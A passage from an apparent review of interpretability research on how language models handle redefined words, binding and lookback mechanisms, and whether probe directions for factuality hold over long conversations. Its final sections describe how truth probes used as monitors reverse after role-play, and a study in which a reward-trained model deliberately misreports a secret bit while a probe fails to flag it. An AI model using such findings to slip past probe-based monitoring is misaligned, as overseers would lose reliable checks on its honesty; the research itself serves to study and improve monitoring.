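| Technical term | "thread" means process (sewing) | 30 | 2.54 | 0.185 |

"Jaguar" and "thread" also have those other meanings in ordinary text, so the definition only has to select a sense the model probably knows. The arbitrary definitions come closest to overwriting, and they produced the most interference. Among these, the "doctor" example produced more than twice the average interference.

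We can't tell from interference alone which word the model preferred. If the neutral margin were 3, a loss of 4 would make the distractor more likely than the target, but with a neutral margin of 16, the same loss would still leave the target much more likely.

The effect of prior preference gives a rough estimate of how far the definition displaces the familiar meaning. If the definition only added a fixed bonus to "forest" and left the existing associations of "doctor" at full strength, each extra unit of preference for "hospital" would reduce the margin by one unit, and the figure in the last column would be 1. If the definition removed the familiar meaning, the figure would be 0. The measured value for arbitrary definitions is 0.202, so the definition seems to suppress most of the familiar preference but not all of it. Noise in the measured preference pushes the figure towards 0, though,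 and so might Wang's separate adjustment for whether the target already beat the distractor without a definition.

For antonyms, the effect of prior preference was not distinguishable from zero, possibly because antonyms such as "small" and "big" are already closely associated, so the familiar word also gives the target some support. The antonym prompts also asked for "a synonym of" the word instead of "a word related to" it, and Wang notes that this could account for some of the contrast with the other kinds.

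### Size and instruction tuning

After adjusting for word frequency, the kind of redefinition and other factors, Wang found less interference in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. But the averages for individual models show that the effect of size depends on instruction tuning, and vice versa.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.67 | 2.56 |
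| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.71 | 1.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.67 | 2.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.33 | 1.31 |

In both model families with two sizes, interference increased with size in the base versions and decreased in the tuned ones. The tuned versions showed more interference than the base versions in the two smallest models and less in the three largest. The sample is small, but the pattern may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about scale. Larger models learn stronger associations, but they may also benefit more from training to follow instructions. In the translation study, too, larger models adopted the new meaning more often.

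A bigger loss of margin doesn't necessarily mean that the familiar meaning has more influence, because models that are more confident in general tend to have larger margins and so can lose more. Dividing the interference by the neutral margin would show whether the models differ in their resistance to the new meaning or only in their confidence.

### Restoring the lost margin

Wang then used activation patching to find where the interference arises. The experiment tested five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using only antonyms and prompts worded as game rules. In one prompt, "small" means "big" and the model is asked for a synonym of "small", with "tiny" as the distractor.

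Wang copied vectors from the neutral run into the conflict run at up to three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the same word in the question. Recovery is the share of the lost margin that the patch restores:

R = (M_patched − M_conflict) / (M_neutral − M_conflict)

where M is the target's final score minus the distractor's. If the margin is 6 in the neutral run and 2 in the conflict run, a patch that raises it to 5 has a recovery of 0.75.

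Patching the new meaning and both occurrences of the defined word gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06, depending on the model. At the same layer, patching only the two occurrences of the defined word gave 0.59 to 0.89, and no other pair of positions did better.

A recovery near 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompts differ only in the defined word, which appears at two of the three positions. In three of the five models, the chosen layer was layer 2 or 3, where the vector for "small" is probably still mostly its embedding. Patching there is therefore close to replacing "small" with the neutral word, which would restore the whole margin. Wang acknowledges this problem with early layers.

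At the third position, both prompts have the same token, "big", so its vector can differ only because of the text before it. Copying that vector improved recovery by 0.11 to 0.36, so the vector for the new meaning depends on which word is being defined.

To test this position separately, Wang kept the other two patches and replaced the vector for "big" with one from another item's definition. Recovery fell in all 142 cases and averaged below zero in every model, meaning the margin became worse than with no patch. The table shows how each of the two patches changed the scores for the target and the distractor.

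| Model | Vector for the new meaning | Recovery | Change in target | Change in distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | same item | 0.99 | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| | another item | −4.26 | −12.8 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | same item | 0.92 | −7.0 | −11.1 |
| | another item | −0.62 | −16.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | same item | 1.05 | +0.2 | −3.7 |
| | another item | −0.54 | −8.0 | −6.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | same item | 1.04 | −1.8 | −5.6 |
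| | another item | −2.43 | −16.9 | −8.0 |
| OLMo-1B | same item | 1.06 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| | another item | −1.14 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Both patches lowered the distractor's score, but the patch from another item lowered the target's score much more. Wang concludes that the model has to preserve support for the new answer as well as suppress the familiar one.

The loss of support may have a simpler explanation. The borrowed vector usually comes from an item with a different target, such as "cold" in "hot means cold". The model would then have lost the definition's vector for "big" and would have little basis for answering "big". Wang says that separating the two explanations would require borrowing a vector from an item with the same target.

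In Gemma-2-2B, the same-item patch restored the margin almost entirely by lowering the distractor's score, while the target's score hardly changed. This means that "small" had apparently made "tiny" more likely in the conflict run without making "big" less likely. The familiar meaning was still active and competed with the new one, as we would expect if the definition added a new meaning without removing the old one.

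The patching results cover only antonym items that showed interference, and prior preference didn't predict the amount of interference for antonyms, so these results can't explain why stronger associations cause more interference in the other three kinds of items. Wang compared only two possible answers instead of letting the models write freely. All the prompts were short, in English, and stated each definition only once. Wang cites a report that repeated substitutions in context can shift a word's representation across layers.

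### One later sentence can reverse the effect

In a real document, more text usually follows a definition, and it may use the word in the ordinary way. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested how one sentence of this kind affects Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They paired each of 30 words with every other word, in both orders, which gave 870 redefinitions. Their example pair is "mouse" and "letter", but the figures below are averages over all the pairs.

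The model receives a rule to interpret "letter" as if it were the word "mouse", then has to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Adding the rule raised the probability of "letter" from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of "mouse" from 18 to 2 per cent.

Next, the researchers inserted a sentence between the rule and the test, using either "mouse" or "letter" where "mouse" would be normal. The table shows the four combinations, with Goworek and Dubossarsky's names for them. When the rule says that "mouse" means "letter", the test is a sentence about posting a letter, so "mouse" is the word that fits the rule.

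| Rule | Inserted sentence | Relation | Rule favours | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | reinforcing | "letter" | almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | competing | "letter" | preference switches to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | contradicting | "mouse" | preference switches to "letter" |
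| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | compatible | "mouse" | "mouse" becomes less likely, but no switch |

Without a rule, the inserted sentences made little difference. "The letter eats crumbs" alone did not lead the model to call a mouse a letter, and it raised the probability of "mouse" by only about 5 points. Goworek and Dubossarsky infer that the model treats a definition as evidence that later text can revise, not as a fixed rule. The general pattern also held when they tested four other wordings of the rule on 56 pairs.

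A simpler explanation, that the model favours whichever word it has just read, accounts for only some of the results. It fits both switches, where the preference moved to the word in the inserted sentence, and the reinforcing case, where the rule already favoured that word. It doesn't fit the compatible case, where "mouse" became less likely even though the inserted sentence had just used it. That sentence may have strengthened the usual meaning of "mouse" and so weakened the rule.

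The term "contradicting" is also debatable, because "mouse" can mean letter while "letter" means mouse, as in a code that swaps the two words. A model using this code would still complete the sentence about the post with "mouse". Qwen switched to "letter", the ordinary word, so it probably had not inferred a swap. It may have stopped applying the rule because the text no longer seemed to follow it.

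The competing case isn't necessarily a failure either. The rule defines how to interpret "letter" but doesn't forbid using the word "mouse", so it is reasonable for the model to use "mouse" again after reading "The mouse eats crumbs". The model's first response to the rule went further than the rule required, nearly eliminating "mouse" from its own writing.

Goworek and Dubossarsky recognise that their test measures which words a model produces, while the rule concerns how it interprets them. One alternative wording told the model to change its interpretation but not its choice of words. A model that followed this literally would have completed the sentences as usual, but the results showed the same general pattern. The switch from "mouse" to "letter" is therefore clear evidence of behavioural override, but weak evidence that the model read "letter" as the name of an animal. Asking about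 the redefined word would test that better, for example by asking whether the letter in "The letter eats crumbs" is alive.

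## Is a new meaning stored in the word or looked up from the definition?

Suppose a prompt says that "doctor" means "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". A model could arrive at "tree" in two ways. With storage, the second "doctor" attends to the definition and copies the forest meaning into its own vector. With lookup, the vector for the second "doctor" mostly keeps the word's usual meaning and only adds a link to the definition. A later position then uses that link to retrieve "forest" directly from the definition.

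Storage and lookup produce the same answers, so a behavioural study such as Goworek and Dubossarsky's can't distinguish them. The difference matters because lookup doesn't require removing the familiar meaning from the word, whereas storage could either replace that meaning or add the new one beside it.

The first "doctor" can't store the new meaning because it comes before "forest", and the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. But *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that such a token can still serve as an address that a later token associates with the new value. Even if a probe finds no trace of "forest" at the first "doctor", the model may still need that position to find the definition.

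### Two tests

One test is to copy the vector for the second "doctor" into a prompt that has no definition, such as "A word related to doctor is". If the vector stores the forest meaning, the model should favour words like "tree". If the vector only carries a link to the definition, the model has no definition to look up in the new prompt and should answer with a word like "hospital". Since any foreign vector might disturb the answer, a useful control is to repeat the test with a vector from a prompt that defines "doctor" as "ocean".

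The result depends on the layer. At an early layer, "doctor" may not yet contain information from the definition. At a late layer, the following positions may already have used the original "doctor", which is another case of the critical window. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence for lookup, and researchers should test every layer.

The other test blocks attention to "forest" from different positions.

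| Positions that can't attend to "forest" | Storage predicts | Lookup predicts |
|---|---|---|
| the second "doctor" | new meaning lost | new meaning kept |
| all positions after the second "doctor" | new meaning kept | new meaning lost |
| both | new meaning lost | new meaning lost |

The block also has to cover the tokens between "forest" and the second "doctor", which could pass on a copy of the meaning. But it should leave the first "doctor" visible, because the second one might get its link from there. Repeating the test on different groups of layers would show which layers the model uses to read the definition. If the model uses both mechanisms, either block alone may have little effect.

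Even a clear failure can be hard to interpret. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) distinguishes context tokens that supply an answer from those that influence where the final position attends. Blocking the words around "forest" might break a lookup by misdirecting attention, even if those words contain no information about the meaning of "forest".

Ok and Lee applied versions of both tests to the answer options in their experiments on prompt order. Most other evidence comes from texts that give people or objects new attributes.

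### Tags that link names to attributes

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob lives in Thailand's. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to track which country belongs to which person, which researchers call binding.

They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching tag, called a binding ID, and adds it to their vectors. For the person e and the country a in pair k, this gives

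vector for the person = f(e) + b(k)

vector for the country = g(a) + c(k)

where f and g represent the person and the country themselves, and b and c represent the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the average difference between the first and second tags. They then used that difference to swap the tags without changing the people or countries. The table shows how often the model still gave the original pairing.

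| Tags swapped | Asked about the first person (%) | Asked about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99 | 100 |
| on the countries | 0 | 3 |
| on the people | 0 | 1 |
| on both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairing, as the theory predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Tags from one task also worked in another. In texts with three people, the model scored 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88 per cent with tags from the original task and 33 per cent for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

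In these equations, the model binds a new attribute to a name by adding a tag without changing f(e). But the experiment only changed the names and countries in the opening text, so it doesn't show what the vector for "Bob" contains when the name appears again in the question, which is the mention that matters for a redefined word.

### A lookup, step by step

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the process through to the answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes her container holds. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, using 80 stories for which it answered the question correctly.

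The mechanism is called a lookback. An earlier position holds an address and some content, and a later position holds a pointer that matches the address. The pointer produces the attention query and the address produces the key. When the query and key match, attention copies the content to the later position. In the example, the model uses two lookbacks.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors for the people and containers hold ordering IDs. Bob's marks him as the first person and Carla's marks her as the second.
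2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector for "coffee" holds copies of the IDs for Carla and her container. It also has its own ID, which marks it as the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, copies of their IDs reach the final position by layer 34. They match the copies at "coffee", and attention brings back the ID for "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final position holds "second drink" but not yet "coffee".
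5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that ID to find the drink and fetch the word "coffee".

To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. They copied the final position's vector from this story into the original story. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers the vector encoded "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector contained the drink itself.

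They tested the earlier steps in a similar way. When they replaced the drinks' vectors at layers 33 to 38 with those from a version that told the two events in the opposite order, the model answered with the other drink. The same happened when they replaced the people's and containers' vectors at layers 20 to 34 and kept the drinks' vectors fixed. They found similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

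This is strong evidence for lookup in these stories. Prakash and colleagues also found copies of the IDs where the question mentions the person and container. The second "Carla" may also have contained some information about coffee, but the model doesn't seem to have relied on it, since the final position held only a link until layer 52.

### More than one kind of link

With only two pairs, "first" and "second" are enough to find the right one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found three kinds of link, which they separated with prompts like these:

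- In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

The researchers copied the final position's vector from the other prompt into the original, just before the model retrieved its answer. The model would then answer "jam" if it used a positional link to the second pair, "ale" if it used a lexical link through the word "Ann", and "pie" if it used what they call a reflexive link, which points to the answer word itself.

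In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and the model relied more on the other two links. A formula that combined all three links matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula based only on a precise positional link scored 0.44, worse than giving every option the same probability.

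The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied vector already contained the answer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed what Ann loved in the other prompt to "cod", a word that did not appear in the original prompt. Copying the vector did not make the model answer "cod", but copying a vector from one layer later did. So the earlier vector held a link to a word that was missing from the original prompt, much as a transplanted "doctor" might.

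Lexical links suit definitions most naturally. In "doctor means forest", the vector for "forest" can record its link to "doctor", and a later "doctor" can match that record. This only works if the later vector still identifies the word, so completely erasing "doctor" from it would make the definition harder to find. The model could in principle keep the word's identity and lose its connection with hospitals, but lookup doesn't require that loss.

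In a wording such as "we call forests doctors", the meaning comes before the word instead of after it, so a model could store the meaning even in the first "doctor". The order of a definition might affect whether a model stores the new meaning in the word or looks it up from the definition.

The distance between a definition and the word's later use could also matter. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added more filler text between the groups, the lexical link in Gemma-2-2B weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position also gave almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. A similar decline might make a model miss a definition near the start of a long contract and give a familiar word a plausible but wrong interpretation.

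Later studies have described these links more closely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for separate positional and lexical signals in the queries and keys that attention compares. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a kind of grid with one index for the entity and another for the relation. The grid needs only about two to five dimensions, and moving a vector to another cell changed which attribute the model retrieved.

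Models also seem to look up information when facts change during a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models tend to gather the relevant text when asked what a box contains, instead of updating a full record after each change.

But *Slot Machines* (2026) found something closer to storage. Attention heads used to answer questions such as "Is anyone tall?" read information about a person from the vectors at that person's own tokens. The next person's tokens also held a copy of this information, in directions mostly at right angles to those holding the next person's own information. One vector can therefore carry information about two people without either replacing the other.

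### Examples that change other examples

Storage and lookup can also work together. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-2 2B learns a task from solved examples, such as pairs of countries and capitals. In the lower layers, the model adds information from earlier examples to the vectors of later ones. In the middle and upper layers, it combines these vectors at the final position to work out the task.

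Bakalova and colleagues tested this by cutting connections between positions, giving the receiving position keys and values from a prompt of random words instead. They first kept only the connections within each example and those to the final position from the examples and the new question. The model kept at least 85 per cent of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60 per cent on capitalising words and naming capitals. With ten examples, restoring some of the connections between them brought every task to at least 90 per cent of normal accuracy.

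A further test used ambiguous examples. In a task that turns present-tense verbs into past-tense ones, "put" stays "put", so the example also fits the task of copying the word. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model was still 95 per cent accurate. Without connections between examples, accuracy was 56 per cent. Restoring a larger set of connections raised it to about 90 per cent.

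Being in a prompt with ambiguous examples apparently changed the model's vectors for the clear examples so that they could outweigh the misleading evidence. Bakalova and colleagues found that accuracy fell drastically when they replaced what the final position read from the clear examples with vectors from a prompt where every example was clear. Replacing what it read from the ambiguous examples with vectors from a prompt where every example was ambiguous had little effect. The clear examples therefore don't seem to have helped by making the vector for "put" represent a past tense.

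The model can therefore get the right answer in an ambiguous context without relying on a changed vector for the ambiguous word. But the comparison with definitions is limited, because the final position mostly needed information about which task to perform. When Bakalova and colleagues substituted other valid examples of the same task, accuracy hardly changed. A definition of "doctor" would be useless if the model retained only the information that some word had been redefined.

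### From names to familiar words

Binding a drink to Carla is easier in one respect than redefining "doctor", because the name doesn't suggest a strong familiar answer that the model has to overcome. With "doctor", the model could look up "forest" from the definition at a later position while also picking up hospital associations from the word itself. This would produce the interference that Wang measured. Storing the new meaning in the word would also produce it if the familiar meaning remained there.

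Some evidence suggests that repeated familiar words take on information from their context. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences that mention a word such as "France" in two different contexts. In a wide range of models, copying the word's vector from one context made the continuation that suited that context more likely. However, "France" keeps its usual meaning in both contexts, and the copied vector might contain either information about the context or a link to it.

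The closest evidence on a changed meaning comes from an experiment with the days of the week. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave models a rule that put the days in a new order, then asked questions such as which day comes one step after Monday. They measured how well the distances between the model's vectors for the seven days, taken at the end of the prompt, matched the new order and the calendar order. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the correlation was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the calendar order.

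David and Fomin found that the vector at the day's token still followed the calendar order, even though that token came after the rule. The new order appeared only as they moved from the day to the end of the sentence. This suggests that context did not overwrite the stored structure, contrary to their claim. It also helps explain the apparent conflict with Park and colleagues, who found that the calendar order remained prominent. They measured the words' own vectors, whereas David and Fomin's main result concerns the final position.

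If the model looks up the new order from the definition, a day's vector should still follow the calendar. But a vector that appears to follow the calendar might also have stored the new order in less prominent directions, because the measure mainly picks up the dominant arrangement.

David and Fomin then replaced the vector for the day in the question with that of another day. Gemma always answered with the day that followed the replacement in the prompt's calendar, whether new or ordinary. The day's vector therefore affects the answer, but both mechanisms predict these results, because the replacement always came from a prompt with the same calendar. Thursday's vector, for example, could already contain its new successor (storage), or it could only identify Thursday, with a later position finding the successor in the rule (lookup).

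Inserting Thursday's vector from a prompt with the ordinary calendar into a prompt with the new calendar would distinguish the two possibilities. If the vector stores the next day, the model should output "Friday". If the model looks up the next day in the definition, it should output the day that follows Thursday in the new order.

No published study appears to have run tests on redefined common words that would show whether the model stores the new meaning in the word or looks it up from the definition. Wang swapped vectors within definitions, but that experiment doesn't distinguish storage from lookup because both depend on the vector for the new meaning.

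A good transplant test could use the method that produced "beer" in the story about Carla. One prompt could define "doctor" as "forest" and then "teacher" as "ocean". Another could define "teacher" as "desert" and then "doctor" as "river". A researcher would copy the vector for the later "doctor" from the first prompt into the second, then ask the model what "doctor" means.

| Answer | What the vector for "doctor" carried |
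|---|---|
| "forest" | the new meaning itself |
| "desert" | a link to the first definition |
| "river" | a link through the word "doctor" |

The question should also require more than repeating the definition, for example by asking whether a doctor has leaves. In Llama-3-70B, the word "coffee" reached the final position only between layers 52 and 56. If "forest" arrived equally late, the model would have about 24 layers left to connect it with leaves. Storing the meaning at the second "doctor" in an earlier layer would leave more layers for that step. A model might therefore look up a definition to repeat it but store the meaning to reason with it, so a test that asked only for the definition could miss the storage.

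## Do directions that stand for concepts keep their meaning through a conversation?

Redefining "doctor" or reordering the weekdays changes the role of particular words. Many researchers look for something more general, a direction in a model's activations that stands for a concept such as "factual" or "ethical" in any text. They usually fit the direction on short, isolated examples and then apply it to much longer texts. If context can change what the direction stands for, a probe that uses it can give wrong results in a long conversation without any visible sign.

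### Why the meaning has to stay fixed

A linear probe for factuality gives each activation h a score

s(h) = w·h + b

where w is the direction and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b once and then keep them fixed, so a positive score counts as "factual" at the start of a conversation and after fifty exchanges alike. Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, relies on the same assumption. The addition should push the model's answers the same way wherever it is made.

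Sparse autoencoders, which earlier sections used to look for separate word senses, carry a further assumption. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive it from the quantity that training minimises:

Σ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ Σ R(zₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, D is the dictionary of directions, zₜ holds the feature strengths, and R penalises using many features. The penalty applies to each token separately. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior under which features at different tokens are independent and the expected number of features is about the same at every token.

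Real activations don't behave like this. Lubana and colleagues found that their dimensionality grew with position in the text, and that the vectors of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance at the next one. In a model with 2,304-dimensional activations, such as Gemma-2-2B, 500 arbitrary vectors would account for 22 per cent of a random vector's variance by chance, so most of the 80 per cent must come from what successive tokens have in common.

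Independence concerns which features occur together, so a feature could violate it and still keep its meaning. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign that the meaning itself might not hold. The sentences before a statement affected its score on truth probes. This is desirable when those sentences support or contradict the statement, but sentences that should have made no difference often shifted the scores too.

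### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a factuality direction through whole conversations, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 3. Their generic questions had yes/no answers that no conversation should change, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became true. This prevented a probe from succeeding just by detecting the word "Yes".

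The researchers completed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token each time. This let them score both answers, whichever one Gemma would have chosen. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, holding back a tenth of the questions for testing.

To summarise the results, they added up the difference between the two scores for each question:

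margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

Suppose that in an empty prompt, the factual answers to two questions score 2 and 1, and the non-factual answers score −1 and −2. The margin is 3 + 3 = 6. If a conversation changes the factual scores to −1 and −2 and the non-factual scores to 2 and 0, the margin becomes −3 − 2 = −5, and the direction now scores the non-factual answer higher for both questions.

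The margin doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. If the conversation had lowered all four original scores by 3, the margin would still be 6, but a monitor that treats positive scores as factual would classify every answer as non-factual. Both problems occurred in one of the conversations described below. Scores fell for all answers to the questions on the conversation's topic, and the non-factual answers ended up scoring higher than the factual ones.

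The first test used a short prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. Two examples follow, including one where the model places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin on held-out questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics also reversed, and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern for both concepts.

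The original direction may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a more robust direction by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and labelling the answers by their truth. This direction had to track truth whether or not the prompt called for reversed answers.

### Conversations that reverse their own topic

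The researchers applied the sturdier direction to two conversations. One, taken from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other authors or models had written both conversations, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had written the replies.

The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The accuracy of Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern.

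| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| the model itself | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Questions about the model itself, such as whether it is a language model, were meant to be generic. The probe's accuracy on these questions fell by more than a quarter after the chakras conversation, perhaps because the model called itself a god there, which bears on what it is. The researchers also chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in these same conversations, which favoured stable results on those questions. But the probe did worse on topic questions than on generic ones at every layer they analysed, so the contrast doesn't depend on the choice of layer.

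The reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, as soon as factuality could be read reliably, and persisted through the later layers. Lampinen and colleagues describe this point as about a third of the way through the model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker change. The 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed, possibly because it is smaller or because it handles long contexts less well.

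The results were similar whether Gemma was given a replay of the consciousness conversation or wrote its own replies live, with the user's messages kept as close as possible to the original. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. In the chakras conversation, adding an exchange where the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back, but it stayed negative.

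Fiction had less effect. The researchers tested two prompts that ask the model for a science fiction story. A story about a civilisation inside the sun left the margin almost unchanged. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model being tested, moved it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. This may be because claims in a story are understood as pretence. Or it may be because the model told each story in a single reply, whereas it spoke in character repeatedly in the conversations. Presenting the chakras conversation as a scene from a play would distinguish between these explanations.

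### Steering that works backwards

Changing activations at the answer token can't test what causes the answer, because the model has already produced it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted another direction at the token just before, which predicted whether the correct answer to a generic question was "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the questions about chakras in an otherwise empty prompt, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, though, adding the direction had similar effects with and without the conversation.

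The backward effect of steering could mean that the direction changed its meaning, or that it kept its meaning and later layers used it differently. Suppose one coordinate of the vector stands for "the true answer is yes". In an ordinary prompt, the later layers turn a high value into "Yes". If a role leads those layers to output the opposite of what the coordinate indicates, raising it will produce "No", although it still stands for the same thing.

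### What did the probe measure?

A probe's margin can turn negative even if no coordinate changes its meaning. Suppose the vector at an answer has one number for whether the answer is true and another for whether the context calls for it. In ordinary prompts, true answers give (1, 1) and false ones give (−1, −1), so the training data doesn't show which number the probe should rely on. A probe that weights truth by 0.2 and context by 0.8 classifies every ordinary answer correctly. On opposite day, when the context calls for false answers, a true answer gives (1, −1) and scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The probe classifies it as false, although the number for truth is still 1.

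In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) deliberately created this situation. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. A Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards misreported the bit to rivals in every test. On ally prompts, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe fitted only on those prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, where guessing gives 0.5, so it almost always ranked a case with a true bit of 0 above one with a 1. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be recovered from them. However, that probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have found a leftover copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit outright.

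In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared honest and lying prompts layer by layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each kind of prompt, they subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. The two directions were parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9, and pointed in nearly opposite directions by the late layers. The same happened when they told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it had to say what was on the left or right from another person's point of view.

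They describe this as the model retrieving the fact and then rotating its representation to fit the instruction. But adding a second component produces the same curve. Suppose the first of the two numbers from before stays at 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every layer. In an early layer the second number is 0, so subtracting the false vector from the true one gives (2, 0) for both honest and lying prompts, and the cosine between these differences is 1. By a late layer the second number has grown to 3 or −3. The difference is now (2, 6) for honest prompts and (2, −6) for lying ones, with a cosine of −0.8. The two directions are now nearly opposite, but true and false statements still differ by 2 in the first number, the truth coordinate.

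Yang, Chan and colleagues also copied the outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the answers, and copying their outputs also rotated the factuality direction. The researchers conclude that the rotation and the lie have a common cause, not that one causes the other.

None of this explains why the sturdier direction reversed, because opposite-day training had already separated truth from the expected answer. But the training had not separated truth from what the speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day knows the right answers and gives the reverse, whereas the character in the chakras conversation believes what it says. A direction for "what this speaker believes" would pass the opposite-day test and still reverse in the chakras conversation. It would also swing back and forth in the argument between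 the two copies.

This agrees with the view of Lampinen and colleagues that the model is playing a role and hasn't changed its underlying knowledge. It also means the direction may have kept its meaning all along, and that "factual" was the wrong name for it. They can't rule out that Gemma still encodes the ordinary facts about chakras in another direction. A probe trained on several role-play conversations and tested on a new one could show whether it does.

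One result seems to conflict with the role-play explanation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, such as Darwin, and scored false claims that each figure would have believed. In character, the model always gave the right identity, but the claims scored only somewhat nearer to true than other falsehoods on the same topics. Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message, but the results hardly changed when they put them in the model's own reply instead, so the choice of speaker doesn't seem to explain the conflict. The prompts may matter more, since those for Darwin and the others mainly described the character, whereas in the chakras conversation the model had already made claims about chakras.

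There may also be more than one direction for truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Probes for one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or was prompted to pose as a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the data performed well in all these cases, so a poor result for one probe doesn't show that a model has no general direction for truth. But Ying and colleagues also found that steering along a general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

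### Context as evidence

A direction can keep its meaning while context moves the model along it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a prompt as evidence for a concept, such as "I am playing a psychopath", and steering as a change in how likely the concept was before the prompt. After N examples, with steering of strength m, the log-odds in favour of the concept are

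log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

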